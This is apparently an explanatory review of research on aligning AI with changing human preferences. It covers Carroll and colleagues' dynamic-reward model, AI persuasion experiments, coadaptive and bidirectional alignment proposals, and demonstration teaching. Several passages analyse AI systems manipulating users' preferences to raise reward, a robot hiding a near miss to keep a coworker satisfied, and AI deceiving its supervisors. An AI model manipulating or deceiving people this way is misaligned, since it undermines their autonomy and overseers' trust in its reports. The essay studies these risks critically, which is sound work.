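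A design study of this size can show that some people want such options, and it can give designers ideas. It cannot show how common these wishes are, because Arzberger and colleagues recruited participants through their own academic networks. They also did not build or test a system, so they cannot say whether any of the roles would lead to better values or even better answers. Many participants expected the system, rather than themselves, to change, and found it hard to get from an incident to a value and then to a design. One participant had no interest in learning prompting tricks. Arzberger and colleagues accept that co-construction could push work onto users and argue that it should be optional.

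The study also does not show that the values existed before the workshop. The facilitators didn't hand out a list of values because they didn't want to influence people, but they did provide a definition, some examples and a sentence to complete. Slovic's experiments suggest that a different format would have produced somewhat different values.

### Preferences as the target of alignment

If people construct their preferences, it is less clear why an AI system should aim to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Preferences come from values and vary with context and over time, so it is hard to see why they should be the final standard.

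The argument depends on how preferences change. When the woman learns that rents would use up the whole pay rise, the assistant can aim at her informed preference, meaning what she would want if she had the facts. It can even aim at what she would want after thinking harder, which is close to the defence of fixed goals at the end of the previous section. But preferences can also change without new information or better reasoning. Someone may practise an art in order to come to appreciate it, or may stop wanting what she has no hope of getting.

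An assistant that serves whatever a user currently prefers may shift her preferences in ways that harm her. It could instead average over the preferences of her past, present and future selves, but that requires weights that are hard to justify, and averaging ignores what makes her one person.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not presume to know the woman's preferences. If the two lives she is considering cannot be ranked, it would help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It would also let her values change through reflection and exploration, without manipulating them.

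They add that RLHF already works somewhat like this in practice, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they want it for themselves. They also accept that matching preferences is fine for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one concern off against another.

This proposal mostly shifts the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which kinds of change are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such standards to agreement among the people affected. Their critique also does not imply that an assistant should help people construct values. An assistant that stays neutral about the job could take an active part by asking her questions, or it could supply the facts and leave the rest to her.

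### Noise around a stable value

Defenders of fixed goals can accept many of these findings and draw a different conclusion. Unstable answers may scatter around one stable value, as readings from a cheap thermometer scatter around one temperature:

y_t = v + e_t

Here y_t is the answer at time t, v is the value and e_t is the error. If the errors are random and independent, they average out, and the mean of 16 answers is four times as precise as a single answer. The learner should then ask more often, and has no reason to conclude that v does not exist.

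Psychologists who study values often assume that a person's ranking of broad values stays fairly stable over years, which supports the reply. If so, someone who has long put loyalty above achievement is unlikely to reverse the order in a month. But a stable ranking may not settle a particular trade-off. The woman could have put loyalty first all her adult life and still not know whether this job is worth this move. Averaging also fails when errors are biased in one direction, as they may have been in the casino, because collecting more prices would only measure the same bias more precisely.

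*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) provides some evidence on how much of this instability is noise. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated a research idea from their own field, then rated it again, typically about three weeks later, without having known that they would see an idea again. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score rose by 0.44, which could easily be chance. Individual scores changed much more. Test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their score exactly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that her judgment had changed.

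These results fit noise at least as well as drift, despite the paper's title. The average shift was not significantly different for people who waited longer between ratings. This does not rule out drift, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Zhang and colleagues also report that the weights people gave to originality, feasibility, clarity and other criteria stayed stable. People who think goals are fixed would predict this, although the result covers only weeks and concerns professional criteria rather than personal values.

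A learner can go wrong in either case. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to the first round of ratings and used it to select ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in people's ratings of the repeated idea. That change was small and could be due to chance, so the correction is uncertain.

To distinguish constructed values from noise, researchers would need to test whether the course of a conversation has a lasting effect. They could randomly assign people facing a decision like the woman's to one of two assistants. Both would give the same facts, but one would start with what each partner would give up and the other with where each job might lead in ten years. Three months later, an interviewer would ask about the decision in several ways, including asking people to choose directly, to name the pay rise that would make a move worthwhile,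 and to consider similar cases they had not seen before.

| What happened in the exchange | Does each person now answer more consistently across methods? | Do the two groups still differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Only noise around a stable value | No | No |
| People discovered a value they already had | Yes | No |
| People constructed a value | Yes | Yes |
| The framing had a passing effect | No | No, though they differed at first |

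If answers varied as much as the Duke ratings did, the study would need roughly 80 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one point. A lasting difference would be good evidence that people construct their values, but finding none would be weaker evidence that they don't, because two routes can lead people to construct the same value.

The researchers would also need to question people in several ways before the exchange, because a lasting difference could mean that an assistant had talked people out of preferences they already held. If people form preferences during the exchange, those whose earlier answers were inconsistent should change the most. If people with consistent answers changed just as much, the assistants would be altering existing preferences.

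## The view that AI influence on values must be limited

An assistant that helps the woman with the job offer form her values could also talk her out of values she already holds, and its training may reward it for doing so. Suppose its developers train it to maximise how satisfied users are after a month. It can score well by helping her reach a decision that suits her, or by lowering her expectations until almost any decision would please her, which may be easier. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and she is genuinely satisfied in both cases.

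*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly without guilt and approves of the outcome, which would have horrified her earlier self.

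Assistance games avoid this problem by keeping the person's goal, θ, fixed. Once θ can change, the motive for manipulation may return.

### A reward function that changes

Carroll and colleagues study this with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible situations.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
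- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′, starting from s and θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward function of a person in state of mind θ.

Here θ covers anything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The model can also use a person's reward function from one state of mind to evaluate events that happen when she is in another. So the woman in week one can have a view on how the assistant should treat her in week four, even if she will disagree with it by then.

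Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with an inaction policy that always does nothing. Under inaction, the person's states of mind θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on follow some probability distribution. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so a system can influence someone without planning to.

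The model also shows when changing preferences make it unclear what the system should do. If one policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, the system can follow it. If no such policy exists, the case is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which state of mind to judge by.

### The conspiracy example

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates the system's inaction at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates inaction at −100 and being shown more theories at 100.

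Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning usually count clicks or other engagement as it happens, so they score each step by the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracy theories, because he is still in his natural state. It gains 100 points each time after that, because he is now a conspiracy theorist. Over five steps, the total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

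| Policy over five steps | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by conspiracy theorist Bob | Scored by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 50 | −500 | 50 |
| Always show conspiracy theories | −500 | 500 | 300 |

Over two steps, influence yields a total reward of 0 and doing nothing yields 20. Over three steps, influence yields 100 and doing nothing yields 30, and the gap grows with each additional step. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind, predictable effects and a change that can't be reversed. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

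A defender of real-time reward could accept the result and say that Bob is better off with 300 points than with 50, but this assumes that a point is worth the same to both versions of him. If natural Bob knew how the system worked, he could exaggerate his objection until influencing him no longer produced more points. Conspiracy-theorist Bob could then exaggerate his enthusiasm, and the exaggeration on both sides could continue without end.

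Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to act against the preferences of every version of the person. In another example, a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 before being influenced, and 25 and 20 afterward. Both versions prefer inaction. Five steps of inaction leave the person unchanged and earn 25 points. But a system that influences the person for four steps and then does nothing earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, because the changed person gives both actions higher scores.

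### Scoring by the person's first preferences

An obvious remedy, scoring every step by the preferences the person had at the start, can lock those preferences in. It protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, the system will draw him back in, even though he now objects. Retraining the system on his current preferences may not end this lock-in, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

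Carroll and colleagues describe similar behaviour in a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. Suppose a player at first cares only about delivering finished dishes. A robot partner that judges outcomes by this initial preference has a reason to stop the player from putting an onion in a pot, because the player might start to like working with onions.

Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates it. Because only his original ambition counts toward the score, the assistant keeps encouraging him to write.

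### Short and long planning horizons

The planning horizon is the number of steps over which a system adds up its reward. In Bob's case, a system with a horizon of one or two steps would leave him alone, so a short horizon may look like a solution. It does rule out influence that takes longer than the horizon to achieve, and it makes influence with a late payoff less rewarding.

However, some influence benefits the system immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. A system with a longer horizon takes the loss of trust into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the system time to find slower kinds of influence, such as building an addictive habit. Lengthening the horizon can even create an incentive to influence users and then remove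 it. In one constructed example, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, worthwhile with six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but base each choice on a prediction of how long the user will keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on the data it generates, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system designed to plan ahead.

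### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different answer to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob pays even with a single step |
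| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences, or make her miserable for the sake of an old goal |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still push her in bad directions, as with Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | It often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
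| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | It allows quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of her, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose that version, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version of her that the system could bring about | It often permits only inaction |

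Several of these objectives resemble existing methods. Inverse reinforcement learning is close to initial reward if giving demonstrations does not change the person. RLHF is close to final reward if each word or part of a word is a step, because raters judge an answer after all of it has had a chance to influence them. An answer can then win by flattering them or hiding information, as a later section discusses. If each complete answer is a step, RLHF is closer to myopic reward. These comparisons are loose because real training mixes judgments from many people in many states of mind.

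Privileged reward corresponds to the earlier defence of fixed goals, in which the assistant serves the life the woman would endorse after careful thought. This works if someone has identified the right version of her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any available method can identify that version, since people's feedback is biased and there is never an ideally informed and calm version of a person to ask.

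### Unambiguous desirability

The last objective in the table begins with a test that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when a person in state of mind θ scores every step. In other words, no version of the person that the system could bring about would rather it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others. The test never compares one version's points with another's, so it avoids the problem with Bob's 300 points.

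The test does allow some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher disagree about which career is best, but they all think staying undecided is worst, so encouraging either career passes the test. Similarly, if every version of the woman with the job offer would rather make some decision than spend years undecided, her assistant could press her to decide. But the test gives the assistant no basis for choosing whether to press her towards the job or towards her partner, which is the choice she needs help with.

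In Bob's case, the system passes only if it does nothing. Showing him even one conspiracy theory fails, because each one lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points compared with doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues expect that only inaction will pass in many settings, and say this may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that the criterion makes alignment trivial unless it comes with a way to evaluate changes in preferences.

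This objection is serious because every version of the person that the system could create has a veto, including versions that only manipulation could create. Suppose a system offers Bob a lesson on checking sources. If it could also have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, that version of him can veto the lesson, even if the system never creates it. A more persuasive system can create more versions of a person, and each added version can only shrink the set of policies that pass. The test therefore gets stricter as systems become more persuasive, so it blocks more help as well as more harm.

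### Penalties for changing preferences

Developers could instead allow influence but reduce the system's reward when it shifts preferences in unwanted ways. Carroll and three colleagues tried this with recommender systems in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their method trains a model to predict how an undeployed recommender would change users' preferences. It then defines certain shifts as safe, such as those that keep users close to their initial preferences or to the preferences they would have after random recommendations. The recommender is penalised for departing from these safe shifts. In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones.

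The simulations are an encouraging first step, but real users are harder to model. Nobody can observe their preferences directly, so developers can check only whether the model predicts their behaviour. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. If people often click on things they don't want to see, a model that treats clicks as signs of preference will overestimate how much they want to see those things.

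A penalty is more flexible than a veto because a large enough benefit can outweigh it, but a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh the penalty for a harmful shift. The penalty's effect also depends on which shifts count as safe. Penalising any distance from a person's initial preferences encourages lock-in, and random recommendations will change people too. If the woman's assistant were penalised for any distance from her initial preferences, this would discourage her from coming to care more about her partner, whether through manipulation or careful thought about her life.

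Later work has moved away from simply minimising change. *Constructive Alignment* treats preference change as something to govern rather than as an error in the data. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from single users to populations.

### How persuasive current systems are

The case for caution also depends on whether AI systems can change people's minds, and the best evidence that they can comes from research on political attitudes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems shifted ratings about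 13 points towards the position they argued for, compared with an unrelated chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings 8.3 points, and professional canvassers 6.9.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

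The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. They still shifted people by nearly 10 points, so limiting length and speed would reduce this kind of influence without ending it. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, so a person may feel well informed by a conversation that has misled her.

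The study is strong evidence of what these systems can do when instructed to persuade. It does not test whether training on user satisfaction leads them to persuade people unprompted. A view on one policy is also probably easier to change than the weight someone gives to loyalty or ambition. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation decision.

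A single conversation therefore leaves only a small lasting change, which offers some reassurance about occasional use but less about an assistant that someone talks to every day. Bob would also return to his natural state if the system stopped, but it scores well because it never does. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or add to the effect.

### Teaching, counselling and informing

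The main objection to limiting influence is that people often want it. Tutoring or counselling has failed if people end up exactly as they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence may be the whole point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. Their definition can count even telling someone facts as influence, because θ can include beliefs. If the assistant tells the woman that rents in the new city would use up her pay rise, and she loses interest in the job, it has influenced her.

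They would prefer not to treat a change in someone's beliefs as a change in her reward function, but current learning methods don't reliably separate the two. Separating them would also require a rule about which beliefs count. One option is to score outcomes by what she would think of them if her beliefs were correct, so that the assistant could not gain by deceiving her. That would help with questions about rents, which have factual answers, but less with how much a career should matter to her.

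It is also not always clear what counts as inaction. A recommender has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that treating ordinary news as inaction in their clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. If the woman asks about rents and the assistant refuses to answer, the refusal may affect her decision as much as an answer would. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable".

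An assistant in daily use cannot avoid influencing people, but neither can doctors, and medicine still has rules about how they may influence patients. The case for caution is more convincing as an argument against rewarding certain kinds of influence than against all influence. Developers could, for example, stop training the assistant on how pleased the woman is after a month and still let it tell her about rents. This would remove one incentive for making her easier to please, though Derek's case shows that a system can change people for the worse without being rewarded for the change itself.

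Developers would still need to decide which kinds of influence to allow, and they cannot do so from the reward numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She gives the nudge −100 while she is tired and 100 once she is energised, the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, and unambiguous desirability forbids both influences.

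One difference may be that Diana asked for a trainer, while Bob never asked to become a conspiracy theorist. The model cannot directly represent this difference, because its reward functions score actions and situations, not changes from one state of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it so that people can state how they want to be influenced. This would help with Diana, who knows roughly what a trainer will do to her. It would help less with the woman and her assistant, because she cannot say in advance which changes in her values she would welcome if she has not yet worked out what those values are. A later section examines tests that philosophers have proposed for judging such changes afterwards.

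## The view that people and AI systems should both keep changing

The woman with the job offer might do best if both she and her assistant kept changing after the first week. The assistant could learn how she reacts when it brings up money. She could notice that it tends to agree with whatever she said last, and start asking it to argue the other side. She might also learn from it about considerations she had missed. On this view, designers should plan for all of these changes instead of fitting the system to a person they assume won't change.

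As in the case for co-construction, designers who ignore these changes leave them to chance. Some failures come from how a person understands the system, and changing the system alone may not fix them. If the woman believes the assistant looked up rents when it guessed them, a better model of her values won't help her. A system built around what she wanted in week one also risks lock-in, which a later section discusses.

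These are good reasons to design for the person's side of the exchange. They don't settle whether the system itself should change her, and the proposals differ widely on this.

### Helping people understand AI systems

The term "bidirectional alignment" comes from *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* by Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024). They narrowed 34,213 publications to 411 papers from 2019 to early 2024 and found that most research treated alignment as a one-way process. Their framework has two directions: aligning AI to humans, which covers the familiar work of getting people's values into a system through means such as ratings, principles and conversation, and aligning humans to AI, which covers how people's thinking and behaviour adjust to these systems.

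Much of the change on the human side comes through education. People learn what AI systems can and can't do, how to interpret their outputs, how to look for errors and bias, and how to match their trust to a system's track record. They also change their behaviour, for example by deciding which tasks to delegate, learning skills from AI tutors, and supporting wider responses such as regulation.

Shen and colleagues define "aligning humans to AI" as support for "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to" AI, which is broader than asking people to conform. Critiquing and adapting can conflict. A user who gets better at criticising her assistant will be less easily swayed by it, whereas if she adapts to it, she may simply have got used to its advice. The definition gives no rule for choosing between the two.

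Shen and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that developers thought effective did not help people spot an AI system's mistakes. In another, AI help with writing changed both how people wrote and how they saw their writing. Both studies support the claim that some effects appear only once people use a system, but neither measured a change in anyone's values. The literature also has large gaps. Shen and colleagues listed 69 example values, mostly based on Schwartz's theory, and none of the 411 papers examined loyalty or ambition, the two that matter most to the woman.

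A later version of the argument, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), still reports significant gaps in research on long-term interaction and mutual understanding. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, lists how to measure bidirectional alignment among the open questions. The research programme has a growing following but does not yet have an agreed test of success.

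### An agent that tracks trust

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, go beyond teaching people about AI and propose an agent that deliberately influences the people it works with. For example, a robot that detects a coworker losing trust in it might slow down or signal its movements more clearly, even though this makes the work take longer.

Formally, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, the same type of problem as in the assistance games. Each situation has two parts, (e, p). The agent can observe e, the state of the task. It cannot observe p, the person's internal state, which includes trust, expectations and comfort. The reward also has two parts:

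R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

Here a is the agent's action, r_task is the reward for progress on the task, and r_sat is the reward for the person's satisfaction. After each action, the agent looks for cues such as words, posture or facial expression, updates its estimate of p, and chooses its next action. Waiting counts as an action because a passive robot may also lose someone's trust.

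Unlike the goal in an assistance game, this hidden state changes with the agent's actions, and the agent earns reward for changing it in a pleasing direction, the kind of incentive that Carroll and colleagues warned about. Some invented numbers show how this could go wrong for a robot that carries boxes past a nervous colleague:

| What the robot does | Task | Satisfaction | Total, weighted equally |
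|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at full speed | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Slows down and signals each turn | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Moves at full speed and conceals a near miss | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Slowing down scores higher than working fast honestly if satisfaction has more than half the weight of the task. But concealment scores higher than slowing down at every weight, because it does better on the task and just as well on satisfaction. So manipulation would not be prevented by any balance between the two rewards, a choice that Tsoi and colleagues leave open.

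They recognise the danger and call it "influential inseparability". An agent that can shape people's states for the better, they write, "inherently possesses the capability to manipulate them for maladaptive ends". They suggest several safeguards and leave all of them to future work:

- a limit on how fast the agent may change someone's trust
- a penalty for behaviour that reduces a person's autonomy
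- formal safeguards that rule out manipulative policies
- messages that openly correct a person's expectations of the agent
- models that track how people's preferences drift over the long term

No one has yet tested these safeguards in the proposed system. A limit on how fast trust can change would block sudden manipulation but not gradual manipulation, and it would also slow a robot's efforts to regain trust after an honest mistake. The autonomy penalty needs a measure of autonomy, which Tsoi and colleagues do not provide. Their main defence is that agents will influence people anyway, and that designers cannot limit an influence they have left out of the model. This is a fair point, but an agent can also use an explicit model of trust to plan how to manipulate people into trusting it more.

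The paper's only data come from a small case study. Students took turns driving a four-legged robot around obstacles, with instructions to drive either competently or incompetently, while others watched without knowing which. The observers' ratings of competence correlated with the instructions at 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. This shows that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, and that people judged it fairly accurately. But human drivers controlled the robot, so no artificial agent was adapting to anyone, and an opinion of a robot's driving is not a value in the sense that loyalty is.

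### A budget for change on both sides

Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment, a method from Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, limits how far each side may move. The AI and the human each begin with a policy for choosing actions and messages. As they learn, training penalises either one for moving too far from where it began:

L = L_task + λ_A × max(0, D_A − τ_A) + λ_H × max(0, D_H − τ_H) + other terms

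Training minimizes L. L_task is low when the pair does well at the task. D_A and D_H are the distances the AI and the human have moved from their starting policies, and τ_A and τ_H are their budgets. A side incurs no penalty until it exceeds its budget. Its weight, λ_A or λ_H, then rises for as long as the excess lasts, which makes the penalty steadily larger. The other terms keep messages simple, bring the two sides' internal representations closer together and discourage unnecessary instruction.

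The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the human at first sends "north" and "east" equally often, shifting to 70 per cent "north" is a distance of about 0.08, and shifting to 90 per cent is about 0.37. With a budget of 0.2, only the larger shift incurs a penalty, and a shift to 90 per cent "east" would incur the same one. Under a similar budget for her values, the woman could grow a little more devoted to her partner or a little more indifferent, and the two changes would count equally.

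Li and Song tested the method on a navigation task. The AI moves through an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles but sees only the squares around it, while the human sees the whole map and guides it with short messages from a fixed vocabulary. The pair reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of trials, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI adapted.

The simulated humans were neural networks that updated their way of communicating about one time in ten when they received a message or instruction, and that sometimes sent the wrong word. Li and Song list the use of simulated humans as a limitation, along with the short trials of at most 80 steps. It affects the budget as well as the result, because training can adjust a simulated human directly to keep it within its limit. With a real person, the system would have to measure how much she had changed and then adjust its own behaviour to slow that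 change.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of mutual adaptation. The one-sided version had a human with fixed behaviour, but it also lacked the instructor and the components for learning messages and matching representations. Any of these could account for some of the difference.

There are also reasons to doubt the success rates. Li and Song tried 15 variants of their method, changing features such as the size of the network or the strictness of the budgets. These variants succeeded in only 3 to 16 per cent of trials, far below even the one-sided version, and Li and Song do not explain why. All 15 rates are multiples of one in 32, which does not fit the 500 trials per variant reported in the appendix. Loose budgets succeeded in 16 per cent of trials and tight ones in 6 per cent, but if each variant had 32 trials, that would be only five successes against two. The method may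 still be worth developing, but these results are weak evidence for it and no evidence about people.

### What people have learned from machines

Experiments with real people have produced better evidence, though on narrower questions. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on people and machines that learn from each other, credits Nikolaidis and colleagues with a formal model of human-robot mutual adaptation in 2016. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes such a model, in which the robot estimates how willing its partner is to take up a new strategy that the robot demonstrates. The robot uses this estimate to decide how to act, and revises it as they work.

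In one test, people shared control of a task with a robot that knew the best goal. One version of the robot only adapted to the user, helping with whatever goal the user preferred. Another ignored the user and always pursued the best goal. A third, mutually adaptive version took into account that users might change their minds, and many did. Across this and two other settings, teams with the mutually adaptive robot performed significantly better than teams in which only the robot adapted, and people trusted the two robots about equally.

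This success in designing change on both sides shows that a robot can lead people to a better strategy without losing their trust. But the robot already knew which goal was best, and the woman's assistant has no such knowledge about her job and her partner. If it estimated her adaptability in the same way, it would know how easily it could influence her, but not what she should choose.

Chess offers a more impressive example of learning. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the chess program's internal representations for concepts that human players might not know but could be taught. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters and measured how much each had learned.

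*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that all four players improved after the teaching. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44, and the average rose from 24 per cent to about 47. The smallest gain could come from solving just one more position, and the preprint also describes a case where the learning failed. Four players are too few to show how reliably such teaching works, but it is striking that some of the world's best players could learn anything this way.

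The adaptation went one way, since AlphaZero learned nothing from the grandmasters. The scoring matters more for the question of values. Schut and colleagues marked the answers against AlphaZero's moves, so a higher score means a player agreed with the program more often. Agreement is a reasonable measure of improvement here because there is independent evidence that AlphaZero plays better than people. It wins games, and the rules of chess, not anyone's opinion, determine who wins.

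Values have no comparable external score. If the woman agreed with her assistant 24 per cent of the time in week one and 47 per cent in week four, she might have come to understand her life better or given in to the assistant. Completing a shared task and reaching a square on a grid are also external scores, so none of these experiments shows that mutual adaptation improves what people care about.

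She can check some of what she learns against outside evidence, by comparing the rents the assistant gave her with actual listings or testing whether she has become better at predicting when it will be wrong. Researchers could therefore measure progress on much of what Shen and colleagues want people to learn, such as understanding a system and trusting it no more than its record warrants. The weight she gives to her career has no such check, even if it changed in the same conversations.

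### AI systems with a say in the values

The most ambitious proposals would have AI systems help decide which values people and machines should share. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that human values must adapt to keep pace with advanced AI. They see no reason why a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in almost every domain, would keep to conventional human values. They argue that such a system would have good reasons to live in harmony with people if people and AI systems worked out shared values together, but say there is no guarantee that it would.

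Zeng and colleagues propose combining outside supervision with an attempt to give AI systems self-awareness and empathy. Supervision would include automatic checks for conflicts with human values, and people would make the final decisions. Empathy is supposed to make a system care about others without being told to. Zeng and colleagues want both parts because the ability to understand other minds could also help a system deceive its supervisors. Under their draft principles, people should respect an AI system's privacy, AI systems should be altruistic and safe, and people and AI systems should trust each other.

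The paper presents no experiments on shared values. It limits the joint design of values to systems at or beyond artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level ability across most tasks), on the grounds that less capable systems could not take part. The final human decision is a weaker protection than it may seem, because people would make it using values that the AI system had helped to shape, and a system that changed those values enough would not need to overrule anyone.

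Anthropic already practices a more modest version of this idea by asking its Claude models to comment on their constitution, the document that sets out the values and character it wants them to have. When it published the current constitution in January 2026, the company said it did not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document was right, because training on the document shapes that endorsement. It also said it wanted to know if Claude disagreed, and that disagreement could change its decisions.

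This is a sensible way to treat the two kinds of answer. Training on the constitution would tend to produce agreement whether or not the document was good, whereas an objection arises despite that pressure and at least gives Anthropic something to examine. An objection can still be an accident of training, and the company decides what to do about it. The woman's approval of her assistant after a month of conversations can be doubted for a similar reason, since those conversations helped form the views she judges it by.

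## Do teaching and questioning improve what is learned?

Better teaching is the most modest benefit that people claim for mutual adaptation. If the woman with the job offer learns how her assistant interprets her reactions, she can choose more informative ones. If the assistant asks good questions, it can ask fewer of them. Researchers can test these claims directly by giving people a goal to teach and checking whether the learner acquires it.

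### Demonstrations meant to teach

In the office-supplies example, the human does best by choosing her actions partly for what the robot will infer from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether real people do this. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal they knew was correct. Others had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

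Any route would identify the goal once the person reached it, but people who were showing chose the more informative route in an average of 1.8 out of three trials, compared with 1.1 for the others. For example, if one goal is at the top right and another at the bottom right, going up first immediately indicates the top one, while going right first fits both.

The paper's model of a teacher gives the probability of showing a path j when the reward function is R:

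P(show j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α

Here P(R | j) is the probability an observer would assign to R after seeing the path, if the observer assumed the person was just doing the task. When α is zero, the teacher picks paths at random, and as α grows, she settles on the most informative one.

In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. People who were showing walked over a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth across safe tiles. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task.

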